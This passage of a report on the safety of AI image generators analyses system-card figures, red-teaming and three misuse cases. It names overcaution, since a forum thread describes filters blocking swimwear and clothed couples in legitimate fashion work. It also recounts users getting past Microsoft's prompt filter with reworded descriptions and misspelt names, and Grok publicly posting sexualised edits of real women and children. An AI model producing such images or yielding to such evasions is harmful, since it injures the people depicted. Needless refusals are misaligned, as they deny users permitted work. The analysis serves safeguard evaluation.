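The two modes reach almost the same final rate of unsafe images in different ways. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, so it made far fewer unsafe images. The checks missed a larger share of the unsafe images it did make, perhaps because the model had already avoided the obvious cases.

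These figures support using several layers. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 156 of the 685 unsafe pictures and the image check missed 87. If the misses were unrelated, about 20 pictures would have passed both checks, close to the actual 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, against an actual 58. The two checks' misses therefore seem largely unrelated, at least for prompts that weren't tuned to get past both at once.

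The image check also did far better than OpenAI's public moderation tool did in JailbreakDiffBench (4.0 per cent). The two tests used different pictures and definitions of harm, but the gap is large enough to make the public tool a poor guide to the safeguards inside ChatGPT.

Even with a miss rate below 1 per cent, a user who sent 100 prompts drawn at random from the standard-mode test would have about a 58 per cent chance of receiving at least one unsafe picture. A real service can suspend the account partway through such a series, but a test of single prompts does not measure the effect of suspensions.

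OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) compares two newer models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on another set of adversarial prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture the safeguards would have let through.

| Subject | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual content | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
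| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0% | 0% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |

OpenAI notes that none of the differences from Images 2.0 is statistically significant. The extremism figures are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, in which one picture would account for 2.56 per cent. Images 2.0 scored 0.9 per cent in April and 1.64 per cent in September, so OpenAI's figures are not comparable from one card to the next.

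Sunburst relied almost entirely on blocking to stop sexual content. Its safeguards blocked 89.1 per cent of those prompts, and 10.4 per cent produced a safe picture. For violence, they blocked 16.3 per cent of prompts, and 83.1 per cent produced a safe picture. The safeguards were weakest against wrongdoing, where they blocked 10.2 per cent of prompts and let through an unsafe picture for 2.86 per cent. If every blocked prompt in this category would have produced an unsafe picture, the safeguards missed more than one in five unsafe pictures.

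Neither 2026 card reports how many harmless requests the safeguards refuse, so a lower rate of unsafe pictures could result from stricter filters that also block more of them.

### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's image models are closer to those in the laboratory studies because they are diffusion models. The *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) describes how Microsoft's red team tested for eight categories of harm, imitating attackers whose skill ranged from typing plain requests to using advanced methods. The developers changed the system in response to the findings, and the red team tested it again. The second round produced significantly fewer findings, and most of those that remained took moderate to high effort to reproduce.

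This design is closer to an adaptive attack than OpenAI's replayed conversations, because the testers returned after each fix. But Microsoft gives no counts, so "significantly" could mean a fall from 100 findings to 50 or to two. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers the newer diffusion model, lists filters for prompts and images and describes safety only as broadly consistent with the previous version.

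Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) lists safeguards ranging from filtering the training data to filters in the finished product. Specialist teams red-teamed the model, and evaluators from outside the development team assessed it separately. The model card compares the model's image quality with its rivals' in detail, with margins of error, but gives no rates for unsafe images or needless refusals.

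In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who make fashion advertisements report that the filter blocks swimwear and even a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. These posts are evidence that false alarms disrupt some legitimate work, but people whose requests succeed have little reason to post, so the thread doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Three cases of misuse

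In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views. The news site 404 Media linked the pictures to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft's image tool, Designer. It reported that the members got past the tool's restrictions by slightly changing names and using descriptions that avoided sexual terms. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit pictures and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content, but it strengthened its prompt filter.

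If 404 Media's account is right, users got past Microsoft's prompt filter with ordinary rewording and a little deliberate misspelling. Nobody outside Microsoft can confirm this, because the company did not publish its logs.

The second case concerns Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image tool built on DALL-E 3. In March 2024, CNBC reported that Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who had tested the tool, had written about it to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. Jones had found that short, everyday prompts could produce violent or sexualised pictures, and that some of these prompts did not ask for such content. CNBC reproduced some of his results. Microsoft then blocked several of the prompts, but CNBC found that related ones still worked.

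The main cause in this case was a weak safeguard. Microsoft would not have had to block prompts one by one if it had had a reliable image checker. The case resembles the innocent prompts in I2P that produce harmful images. It is the only one of the three cases in which the user, too, might have received something unwanted.

The largest case involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. From late December 2025, X users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, asking Grok to put them in revealing clothing. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. X restricted the feature to paying users and then, in mid-January, announced that it would block such edits of real people.

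The users in the Grok case mostly asked openly, so the safeguard was either absent or far too permissive. Better safeguards were already technically possible. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator nine months earlier, it barred users from editing realistic photographs of children and used a classifier to recognise them. That classifier found 97 per cent of the children in OpenAI's test but wrongly labelled some young-looking adults as children. The Grok case also involved editing photographs, so it provides little evidence of how a text-to-image model responds to a prompt alone.

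None of the three cases required a nonsense suffix or a gradient search. They resemble the visual synonyms of 2023 much more than the optimised prompts emphasised in laboratory work, although the misspelt names in the Swift case resemble the typo attacks. Public cases are a biased sample, however, because simple methods spread quickly and attract reporters, while a skilled attacker who keeps a working prompt secret may never appear in the news. Microsoft found that the remaining failures took more effort, which suggests that optimised prompts could matter more once a service has blocked the easier methods.

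### Legal consequences

Regulators responded to the Grok case within weeks. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, California's attorney general began an inquiry into xAI, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act. These inquiries concern the companies' duties to prevent harm, so an operator cannot answer them simply by blaming the user who wrote the prompt.

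In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Both provisions apply after the image has been made.

The European Union has gone further by regulating the AI systems themselves. An amendment to its AI Act, in force since July 2026, adds bans covering AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026.
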